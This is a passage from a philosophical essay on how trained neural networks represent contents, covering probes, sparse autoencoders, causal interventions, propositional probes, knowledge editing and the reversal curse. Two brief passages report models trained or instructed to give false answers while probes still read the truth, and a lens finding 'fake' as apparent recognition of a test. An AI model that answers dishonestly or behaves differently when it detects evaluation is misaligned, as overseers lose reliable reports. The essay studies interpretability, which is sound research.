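Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a small network of 16 input nodes, four hidden nodes and one output node. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another network on the same propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The second network's weights differ from the first's in many places, and no node or group of connections stores the additional proposition. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given answer, since every answer depends on weights that are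 also used for the other propositions.

The delta rule shows why learning has this effect. Suppose one proposition activates input nodes 1 and 2, another activates nodes 2 and 3, and all four activations are 1. If the output for the second proposition is too low by 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the rule raises the weights from nodes 2 and 3 by 0.04 each. Because both propositions use node 2, the net input for the first also rises by 0.04, although the network has learned nothing new about it. Further training can correct any resulting error, but only by changing the shared weight again.

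Andy Clark replied that this description is at the wrong level for finding beliefs. Separate states may not be visible in individual weights, but grouping the hidden patterns into clusters can reveal them. Shea's theory supports this, since it gives clusters contents and effects of their own. However, the reply works better for passing thoughts than for lasting beliefs. Lormand distinguishes transient representations, which exist while a network is going from input to output, from standing ones, which exist at other times. Clusters of activation are transient. Finding a separate pattern whenever the network processes the proposition that dogs have fur does not show that it stores this belief separately when it is processing something else.

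Egan questioned the other half of the argument. She defends a minimal view of everyday psychology, on which attributing beliefs to people implies little about how their brains are organised, so connectionist discoveries could hardly refute it. This view fits Henry less well than it fits most talk of belief, because we do seem to assume that he can forget one thing and nothing else. But a network could behave as Henry does without having a separate part for each belief. If further training changed only its answer to one question, then, judging by its behaviour, it would have lost one belief.

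Clouseau's case is more difficult, because he behaves the same way whichever belief he used. If his beliefs about the hotel and the train are both spread over the same weights, there may be no fact about which one led him to his conclusion. That would be an important discovery about reasoning, but it would not make the contents coarse. A network can store two propositions in the same weights and still answer questions about each differently, even if the propositions are that Hesperus is bright and that Phosphorus is bright.

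## Finding and labelling representations in trained networks

McClelland and Rumelhart knew what each node in their reading model was for because they had wired it by hand, but training doesn't label a network's hidden nodes. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For every token it reads, each layer produces a list of activations that may be thousands of numbers long. To say what these activations represent, researchers need to know which vehicles to look at, which contents to consider, and whether the network uses the information they find.

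Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe three hypotheses about the vehicles that carry information in a network. The information might be in single nodes, in directions in activation space that can be read with a weighted sum of activations, or in patterns that take a more complicated function to read. For example, a network with two nodes could represent that a word is plural by a high activation in the first node, by a high sum of the two activations, or by the two activations having opposite signs. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, so the right hypothesis may differ from one content to another.

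### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a network's input from the network's activations. To look for grammatical number, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the activations, and labels each sentence's subject as singular or plural. She trains the probe on the activations and labels from some of the sentences and tests it on the rest.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains that a successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a property, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. If half the subjects are singular and half are plural, our uncertainty about number before we look at the activations, its entropy, is 1 bit. The probe's average loss on the test sentences is at least as high as the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations.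 A loss of 0.2 bits therefore means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are directly relevant to informational theories such as Dretske's. But a probe can find information that the network does not use. For example, the pixels in a photograph of a printed word carry information about which word it is, and a powerful enough classifier could extract it, although no pixel represents a word. The more complicated the probe, the more of the computation it may be doing itself.

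Harding therefore sets three conditions for a set of activations to represent a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test whether a network uses some piece of information, an experimenter removes it from an activation, leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, and checks whether the network performs worse. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If the two probabilities are about equal after the experimenter removes the information about grammatical number, BERT was apparently using that information. However, the change might also have scrambled the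 information about which noun is the subject, in which case we could not tell which of the two BERT needed.

The experimenter also has to know what it takes to remove the information. Nobody knows how the later layers use an activation, so Harding requires that the change to the activation make every plausible successful probe less certain about the property. Which probes are plausible is an open problem, but one constraint is that a probe should be linear if the rest of the network is.

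The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. She changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, her explanation was probably right. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but omits the one for misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The condition is still worth keeping for deciding between contents, because candidates that fit a network's successes equally well may differ in which of its responses they count as errors, as the candidates for the frog's cell do.

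Harding's conditions can't separate contents that always occur together. Suppose one researcher trains a probe on the reading model for "the word WORK is present" and another trains one for "the letters W, O, R and K are present in that order". Every display gets the same label from both, so they have the same training data and can end up with the same probe. The test for whether the network uses information about the word also fails, because it requires removing that information while leaving the information about the letters untouched. This is impossible when each probe for one is also a probe for the other. Harding acknowledges that the demand to leave everything else unchanged is strict and that experiments will only approximate it, but in this case even an approximation is impossible.

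### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which finds only properties that someone thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying, to rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items latents, and often call a latent a feature when they take it to represent one thing.

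*BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses the method to find differences in performance between language models, gives the two steps as

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f(x) W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation pattern. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a bias for each latent, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to 0. The output f(x) is the list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂.

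Training minimises a loss that, in a common version, has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latent activations)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises latent activity, so that most latents stay at 0 for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents.

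For a small example, take a layer of two nodes and an autoencoder with three latents. The decoder biases are 0.

| Latent | Label | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | (1, −0.75) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | square | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | red square | (2.5, 2.5) | −5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A red circle gives the activations (2, 0). Latent 1 is 2 and the other two are 0, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is exact. A red square gives (1.2, 1.6). Latent 1 receives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, latent 2 receives −1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2, which becomes 0, and latent 3 receives 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is also exact.

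A person, or often another language model, then labels a latent by reading the passages in which it is most active and describing what they have in common. A good label should also predict when the latent will be active in new passages.

The result is a list of thousands of labelled units, rather like an ultralocal network. But the node for WORK in an ultralocal network represents that the word is present, which Lormand would call a simple proposition, whereas a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" names a topic. The latent might be active for "The Golden Gate Bridge is red", "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Paris" and "Is the Golden Gate Bridge closed?", and the label doesn't distinguish between their meanings. Expanding the label to "this text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge" would make it a proposition, but one about the text. A model that represented only such propositions would not represent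 any claims about the bridge itself.

### Whether the latents are the network's own units

In the example, a smaller autoencoder with only the directions for "red" and "square" could also reconstruct the pattern for a red square, (1.2, 1.6), exactly, by setting "red" to 1.2 and "square" to 1.6. The two descriptions fit the network equally well but differ in the second term of the loss. If λ is 0.1, that term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the single latent "red square" and 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for the pair, so training favours the single latent when the autoencoder has enough latents to include it.

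This produces two effects that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) study in *A is for Absorption*. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder has several specific latents where a smaller one has a general latent. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate in some cases it should cover, and a specific latent activates instead. Latent 1 above looks like a detector for red things, but it responds to red circles and not to red squares. Someone who labelled it from the cases in which it is most active would call it "red" and be wrong about when it activates.

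Latent 1's inactivity for red squares is a property of the autoencoder, and the network may still represent them as red. The first node is at 1.2 for a red square, and a probe could read the colour from it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of atomic features. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method called stitching. Some of these latents added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, so its list was incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It often broke a latent down into a combination of latents like those of a smaller autoencoder, much as (0.6, 0.8) breaks down into 0.6 of "red" and 0.8 of "square". They suggest looking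 for other ways to find atomic features, or choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that even autoencoders of the same size learn partly different features when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 latents for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same effect in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several designs of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those that penalise activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not a list of what the model really uses.

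The 30 per cent can be read more charitably. If a model has millions of features, two autoencoders might each find a different part of the full list, and both parts could be correct. Stitching gives this reading some support, since it shows that the autoencoders' lists are incomplete. But the reading has more difficulty explaining why latents break down into other latents, because the same information then appears once as a single item and once as several. For most latents, then, a label is a hypothesis about one way of dividing up the activations. Labels are safer for latents that appear with every seed, although these latents too might reflect the training text more than the network.

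Whether the network treats "red square" as one unit or two depends on how later layers use it. If a later node responds to red things of every shape, and that response relies on the "red square" node's activation, the network treats colour separately from shape.

### Swapping activations

To find out what later layers respond to, researchers intervene on the activations. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input and replace part of its activation pattern with the values that part takes on a different input.

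In one task, a network sees four shapes in a row and should answer "yes" if the left pair and the right pair both match or both fail to match. One algorithm works out whether each pair matches, first the left and then the right, and compares the results. For circle, circle, star, star, the answer is "yes". The network is then run on circle, square, moon, moon, and the activation of the component that supposedly represents whether the left pair matches is copied into the first run. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give.

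Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, roughly, a network implements an algorithm if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the states into interventions on the variables, so that corresponding interventions always have corresponding results. This is stricter than successful probing, because a probe can find information that the network ignores, and intervening on that information would not change the network's answer.

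The component need not be a node or a group of nodes, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, it can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it. The most important assumptions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and that for each layer and each possible answer, some activation pattern produces that answer.

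The shapes example shows roughly why. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough map can itself compute whether the left pair matches and put the result in one coordinate. When a swap changes that coordinate, the map has to convert the new coordinates back into an activation pattern, which can be one that makes the network output "no". The swap then has exactly the predicted effect, even if the network never compares the left pair separately.

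Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice:

- On a version of the four-item task, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, a complicated map reached over 80 per cent accuracy with an untrained network whose weights were random.
- They also used sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm depends on the order of the names. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complicated maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.
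- The largest of these models began to master the task at around training step 3,000. The most complicated map gave nearly perfect accuracy both before and after this point.

One algorithm, which only copies the first item, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, as one would expect if they measured what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that even linear maps can fit spurious features, by using a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

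Suppose one node is at 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones but has no effect on anything later. A second node is always at 0 for real sentences, although a value of 1 would make the network choose a plural verb. Some other part of the network normally chooses the verb. The two nodes are at (−1, 0) for a singular sentence and (1, 0) for a plural one. If we replace the singular sentence's position along the diagonal, the direction in which both nodes increase equally, with the plural sentence's position, the nodes move to (0, 1). The second node is now at 1 and the verb becomes plural, so the diagonal seems to represent number. Swapping either node alone doesn't change the verb, because the first has no effect and the second is at 0 in both sentences.

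The other response is to require that a map predict something new. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed on the test sentences. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such analyses, and Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about representation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This seems the better response, because a map can in effect memorise the right swaps without revealing much about the network. If it also predicts the effects of swaps on new kinds of input, it has probably captured something the network does. An untrained network is also a useful control, because if the method does equally well on it, the result is no evidence of anything learned.

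Yet two descriptions may make the same predictions even for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of two simple circuits for the four-item task. One has a component for the left pair and a component for the right pair. The other has a component D1 for the left pair and a component D2 for the final answer, and nothing that is on exactly when the right pair matches. But one can recover that information by checking whether D1 and D2 are equal:

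| Left pair matches | Right pair matches | D1 | D2 | D1 equals D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | no |

So there is an exact translation between the circuits. In the second circuit, pretending that the right pair matches means making D2 copy D1. Whether the second circuit represents the right pair therefore depends on whether this counts as intervening on a single part of the circuit. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for translation may admit too many claims about representation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented.

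Interventions can sometimes distinguish contents that probes cannot, such as a figure's number of corners and its number of sides. If the count changes when the activation that represents one corner is swapped, but not when the activation that represents one side is swapped, the network is counting corners. But interventions can't distinguish two candidates that have the same causes and effects throughout, because every swap gives the same result for both.

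### From topics to propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. His central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. Each entry in such a log must contain a whole proposition and the AI system's attitude to it, and a list of active features supplies neither.

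Suppose a language model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A feature list might contain Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but it would be the same if Greg were the physicist. Smolensky's coffee pattern had the same problem with heat and smell. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, address it in a small world of names, countries, occupations and foods. Their method has three steps:

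1. For each of these four domains, a linear probe examines the activations at every token and either picks out a value, such as "nurse", or reports that there is none.
2. For each country, occupation or food that the probes find, a measure of binding compares its activations with those of each name and selects the best match.
3. The program writes down the pair as a proposition. The kind of attribute determines the relation, so an occupation always gives "works as" and a country always gives "lives in".

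The second step relies on an earlier finding that a token's activation is approximately the sum of two parts, one for the word and one that binds it to other words. If an experimenter swaps the binding parts of two names, the model answers questions as if the two people had swapped attributes.

Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's activations that bind names to attributes. They first cancelled the difference between these parts for the two people in a text, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small joint changes to the activations of a name and an attribute made the correct answer more likely. In Tulu-2-13b, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the binding. Swapping the activations in these dimensions swapped which attribute the model paired with which name, even in texts with three people, which is causal evidence that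 the model uses these dimensions.

Each test text contained six propositions about two people. The table gives the average overlap between the propositions in the text and those each method returned. The overlap is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Text | Questioning the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
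| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories in Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The binding measure accounts for much of this. A method that found every word but assigned three of the six attributes to the wrong person would share three propositions with the text out of a total of nine, an overlap of 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap for template sentences was also 0.33. The scores hide many small errors, though, since the probes returned exactly the right six propositions for 55 per cent of the short stories and 26 per cent of the Spanish ones.

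In the last two rows, the probes recover what the text says about the people even though the model gives false answers. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the text faithfully even when its answers are unfaithful. That is reasonable for these tests, but it leaves open what attitude the model has to the propositions, because the model would also need to track people's occupations in a text it treated as fiction.

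The contents are coarser than the notation suggests. The activations need not distinguish living in a country from being born there, since the program adds "lives in" whenever it finds a country. The binding measure is also symmetrical, so it could pair John with Mary but could not show which of them loves the other. To show that, researchers would have to find the model's representations of roles, like those in Smolensky's tensor products. Feng and colleagues name this as a next step. Their measure also did not clearly separate the second person from the third in texts about three people.

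Where one looks for the vehicle also matters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects go into and out of seven boxes. Probes on the model Llama-3.1-70B did not find the state of all the boxes in its activations at the final token. This is compatible with the results of Feng and colleagues, who read each attribute from its own place in the text. The information may be spread over many tokens, with no single pattern representing the whole situation. The study also illustrates that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. If each of seven boxes holds three different objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86 per cent of the time.

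### Words a model is ready to use

Most of these methods require an observer to supply the labels or the domains. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the labels from the model's own vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation affects the tokens the model is likely to produce, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts to separate an activation's general effect on the model's output from effects specific to one context. The lens gives a ranked list of words for each activation it is applied to.

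In one example, the user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counts, the lens detects "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, although neither word is in the instruction or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations by suppressing them. The model could still write fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

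This improves on naming latents by inspection because the labels depend on what the activations do in the model, but they are still single words. An observer who sees "halfway" will naturally read it as "the counting is halfway done", but the lens gives only the one word. In tests of the model's behaviour, the lens sometimes finds "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as recognition that the situation is a test. The same words might occur if the model were only considering whether the situation was a test, or had noticed that one document in it was a forgery. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what "fake" applies to and what attitude the model has.

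The decomposition into words is not unique either. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so many combinations of words can add up to the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues reduce the number of possible combinations by allowing only a few words in each, and they describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

The distinctions the lens draws also depend on its vocabulary. Two names for one person are different words, and the lens can rank one above the other even if the model treats everything it has read under either name as information about the same person. The lens might also give one word for two people who share a name. A difference in the lens's words is therefore evidence of two vehicles, but only further tests of how the model uses them could show whether they differ in fine-grained content.

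## Testing whether a trained network separates contents with the same reference

An experimenter can test whether a model treats two names as names for one thing by changing what it has learned under one name and checking whether its answers under the other name also change. For example, the experimenter can train the model on the claim that Hesperus has no moons, then ask it whether Phosphorus has any.

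### What the results could mean

If the answers under both names change equally, the network probably uses one stored item for both. If only the answers under the first name change, the network has at least two stored items, as a person in a Frege case would. The result could also fall in between, with only some facts carrying over to the second name, or every fact carrying over weakly.

All of these results could have other explanations:

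- *Overlapping spelling.* A model reads tokens, and two names can share some. What it learns about "Prince" could affect its answers about "Prince Roger Nelson" only because both contain "Prince".
- *Rarity.* A model may fail under the second name because it has hardly ever met that name and can't answer anything about it.
- *Shallow cues.* A model that guesses people's birthplaces from the look of their names can be right under both names without having learned anything about the person.

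Separation is sometimes correct. Someone who has never heard that Hesperus is Phosphorus has no reason to apply what she learns about one to the other. The test therefore needs one round before the network receives this identity statement and one round after.

### Editing a fact under one name

Researchers who edit models already run part of this test. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) changed single facts in language models and checked what else changed. In their example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In one of their six checks, they ask for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. Most of the editing methods they tested alter the model's weights, but one only adds a sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the prompt.

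Accuracy on the alias questions was at least 86.8 per cent for every combination of model, method and dataset. Accuracy was much lower on questions about the logical consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit makes Nicholas Prince's sibling, then Prince is also Nicholas's sibling. For the model GPT-J with the editing method ROME, accuracy on these questions was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

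The way Cohen and colleagues selected questions favours the alias result, making it weaker evidence of sharing than it appears. They counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Where an edit replaced an old answer, the test therefore included only aliases under which the model already gave that answer, and would have excluded any alias that the model had never connected with the person.

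Spelling is another problem. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) show how learning about one thing can alter a network's representation of another. Suppose a layer builds the representations of two names from three hidden nodes, whose activations are (1, 1, 0) for the first name and (0, 1, 1) for the second. If an error concerns only the first name, a training step moves its representation in proportion to 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. The step also moves the second representation in the same direction, in proportion to the overlap, (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1. The second therefore moves half as far, even if the names belong to different people.

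An experimenter could check whether the shared word explains the result by asking about someone else whose name contains "Prince". If the network also names Nicholas as that person's sibling, the edit has merely spilled over. Cohen and colleagues leave checks on other subjects to existing benchmarks, so their alias score doesn't show whether an edit carries over because two names refer to the same person or because they share a word.

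Later scores vary more. On 100 edits to facts about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports perfect alias accuracy for two newer methods and 13.1 per cent for an older one, MEMIT. MEMIT's low alias score does not show that it separates names, because it apparently damaged the model more generally. It also scored only 7.4 per cent on keeping other correct answers, such as Prince's existing siblings, while both newer methods scored 100 per cent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that scores on this benchmark are averaged only over successful edits, which numbered between 18 and 99 in its own tests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

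### The same question under different names

A simpler experiment asks an unaltered model the same question about the same subject under two different names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers from, say, "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names or spellings for the subjects. One of the 13 models they tested, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but said he was an actor when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also made the opposite mistake, getting a footballer's sport right under his nickname, Pepillo II, but wrong under the name José García Castro.

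In a pilot, Pythia-12B gave one right answer and one wrong one in 23.7 per cent of 14,489 pairs. When it was right under the title of the Wikipedia article, it was also right under the other name in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with only about 8 per cent when it was wrong under the title. The model was therefore much more likely to be right under one name if it was right under the other, but this may be because some facts are easier to guess.

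Changes in punctuation or accents mattered least in the main study, and aliases and abbreviations mattered most. We would expect this if similar spelling helps a model recognise a name, so tests with names that are spelled very differently are better evidence about whether the model connects two names for one person.

Nishida and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a name's frequency from that of its bearer's by counting how often each name occurs in the training text and how often the person or thing occurs under any name. For Pythia-12B and article titles, the correlation between overall frequency and accuracy was 0.148 after they controlled for the title's own frequency. The correlation between the title's own frequency and accuracy was −0.009 after they controlled for overall frequency. For alternative names, the two correlations were 0.146 and 0.064. Text that uses one name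 therefore seems to help the model answer under another, which is evidence against the model storing facts completely separately for each name. But the correlations are small, and texts may simply state facts about well-known people more often next to whatever name they use.

Answering questions under both names is also a different ability from saying that they name the same thing, and *UniEdit* (2025), another editing benchmark, tests the two separately. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names named the same thing, it accepted 33.4 per cent of the correct pairs and rejected 71.1 per cent of the incorrect ones, an average of 52.2 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. A model might therefore connect some facts across two names but fail to endorse the sentence that identifies them.

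*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) proposes testing whether a network answers consistently across translations and paraphrases, motivated by Frege's distinction between sense and reference. It treats a translation as a possible change of sense. A network that has two senses but no information that they share a reference might therefore answer inconsistently, but so would one that merely recalls facts badly.

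### Names in two languages

None of these experiments controls what the model originally learned under each name. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, do so with English and Persian, whose scripts have no letters in common. They took a language model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and removed information about the subjects of 500 facts from that text. For the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, they had three ways to do this:

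1. Remove every Persian sentence that mentions both Einstein and Princeton.
2. Remove every Persian sentence that mentions Einstein.
3. Replace every sentence that mentions Einstein with a neutral one that contains his name but not the facts.

They also trained a control model on Persian text with a similar amount of other material removed, to separate the effect of losing the facts from the effect of losing text.

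The models then had to choose the right answer from five, so guessing would score 20 per cent. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, they were other large Iranian cities, so recognising a name as Persian helped little. The models appeared to transfer substantially more when the wrong answers were chosen at random.

Under the strictest removal, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred. Oji and colleagues conclude that frequent mention in English is necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

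This is better evidence of separation than inconsistent answers, because the experiment controls spelling, shallow cues and the source of each fact. But it may not show that the network fails to use what it has learned about identity. If the Persian text never mentions Einstein, it gives the model no reason to connect his Persian name with his English one. A person in the same position might not connect them either. The models are also small, with 572 million parameters, and larger ones may transfer more.

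### Identity in one direction

When we tell someone that Hesperus is Phosphorus, we expect her to be able to use the information in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description was supposed to fit only one person, so the sentence in effect identifies the person named with the person described.

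There were 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, which all kept the name and description in their original order. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

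After training with the name first, the network gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. In a less controlled test by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given those parents, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time.

This failure is poor evidence that the name and the description have different contents for the model. Sameness of content is symmetric, but the model succeeds in one direction and fails in the other. The same models also easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieving what they stored during training.

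Later experiments support this, finding that changes in training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy in one reversed direction for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved reversal by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

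Wang and Sun offer an explanation that bears more directly on vehicles. They gave each person in an artificial world a single unique vector instead of a name. They trained an ordinary language-model architecture on facts about some of these people in both directions, and on facts about the others in only one. It learned to reverse the facts about the others, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. When each person had a two-token name instead, accuracy was 0.0 per cent.

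They suggest that a network with names represents a person one way in its lower layers, when it reads the name, and another way in its upper layers, when it predicts the name, and that training does not connect the two. If so, even one name can have two vehicles in one network. It is implausible that "Mary Stone" changes its content when it moves from the beginning of a sentence to the end, so a difference in vehicles is not enough to establish a difference in content.

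Wang and Sun's most successful remedy combines prediction of whole concepts with a special memory that in effect gives each distinct name its own entry. They note that this would impede learning where several names are synonyms. Although a network of this kind would be better at reversing facts, it would be worse at discovering that two names belong to one person, which is a drawback for the substitution test.

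### Sentences about what other people believe

Someone who doesn't know that her neighbour Yuri Gagarin has been in space may want to meet him without wanting to meet the first person in space. Replacing one expression with another for the same person can therefore turn a true sentence about what someone wants into a false one. Philosophers call this referential opacity.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large distinguish contents that have the same reference. They trained probes on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description for the same thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent, but a sentence about wanting to meet Gagarin is not equivalent to one that replaces his name with a description.

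The probes classified every pair of simple sentences correctly, but they could do so just by detecting a verb such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined a clause without such a verb to one with it, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the referring expression in only one clause. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where chance is 50 per cent. The GPT-2-XL probe classified most pairs as equivalent, so it was right about 85.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5 per cent of the non-equivalent ones.

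Both models are much weaker than current ones, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. More importantly, the experiment tests something different from the substitution test. Wu and colleagues kept only names and descriptions that the models could already connect when prompted, then tested whether a model that makes the connection also represents that someone else may not make it, whereas in a Frege case the thinker herself fails to make the connection.

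A system could pass either test and fail the other. A program might keep one file for Superman and Clark Kent, with a rule against exchanging the names after "believes". It would handle sentences about Lois Lane's beliefs correctly, but nothing in its own file would distinguish Superman from Clark Kent. The network with two unconnected nodes for Venus, by contrast, separates evening and morning sightings but can't represent anyone's beliefs. A substitution test should therefore use plain facts about the person or planet and leave out what anyone believes or wants.

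### Whether a model's words refer

All these experiments assume that the two names refer to the same thing. If a language model's words don't refer to anything, the model can't have two contents with the same reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that what these models produce has no meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference may require much less than people suppose. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's head. In one of their examples, Lucy learned the name "Peano" from other speakers. She has never had contact with the mathematician, and her only belief about him is false, but she can still refer to him because the people she got the name from did. A model's training text also comes from people who used names to refer, and Mandelkern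 and Linzen think this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replies that Lucy may lack knowledge of Peano and still intend to refer to him. The externalist claim that she can refer to him without that knowledge therefore doesn't show that a system could refer without the intention. This is a fair objection to moving directly from Lucy to language models, but it leaves open whether reference always requires such an intention. The reading model's nodes had no intentions, yet they could still have contents according to causal and functional theories.

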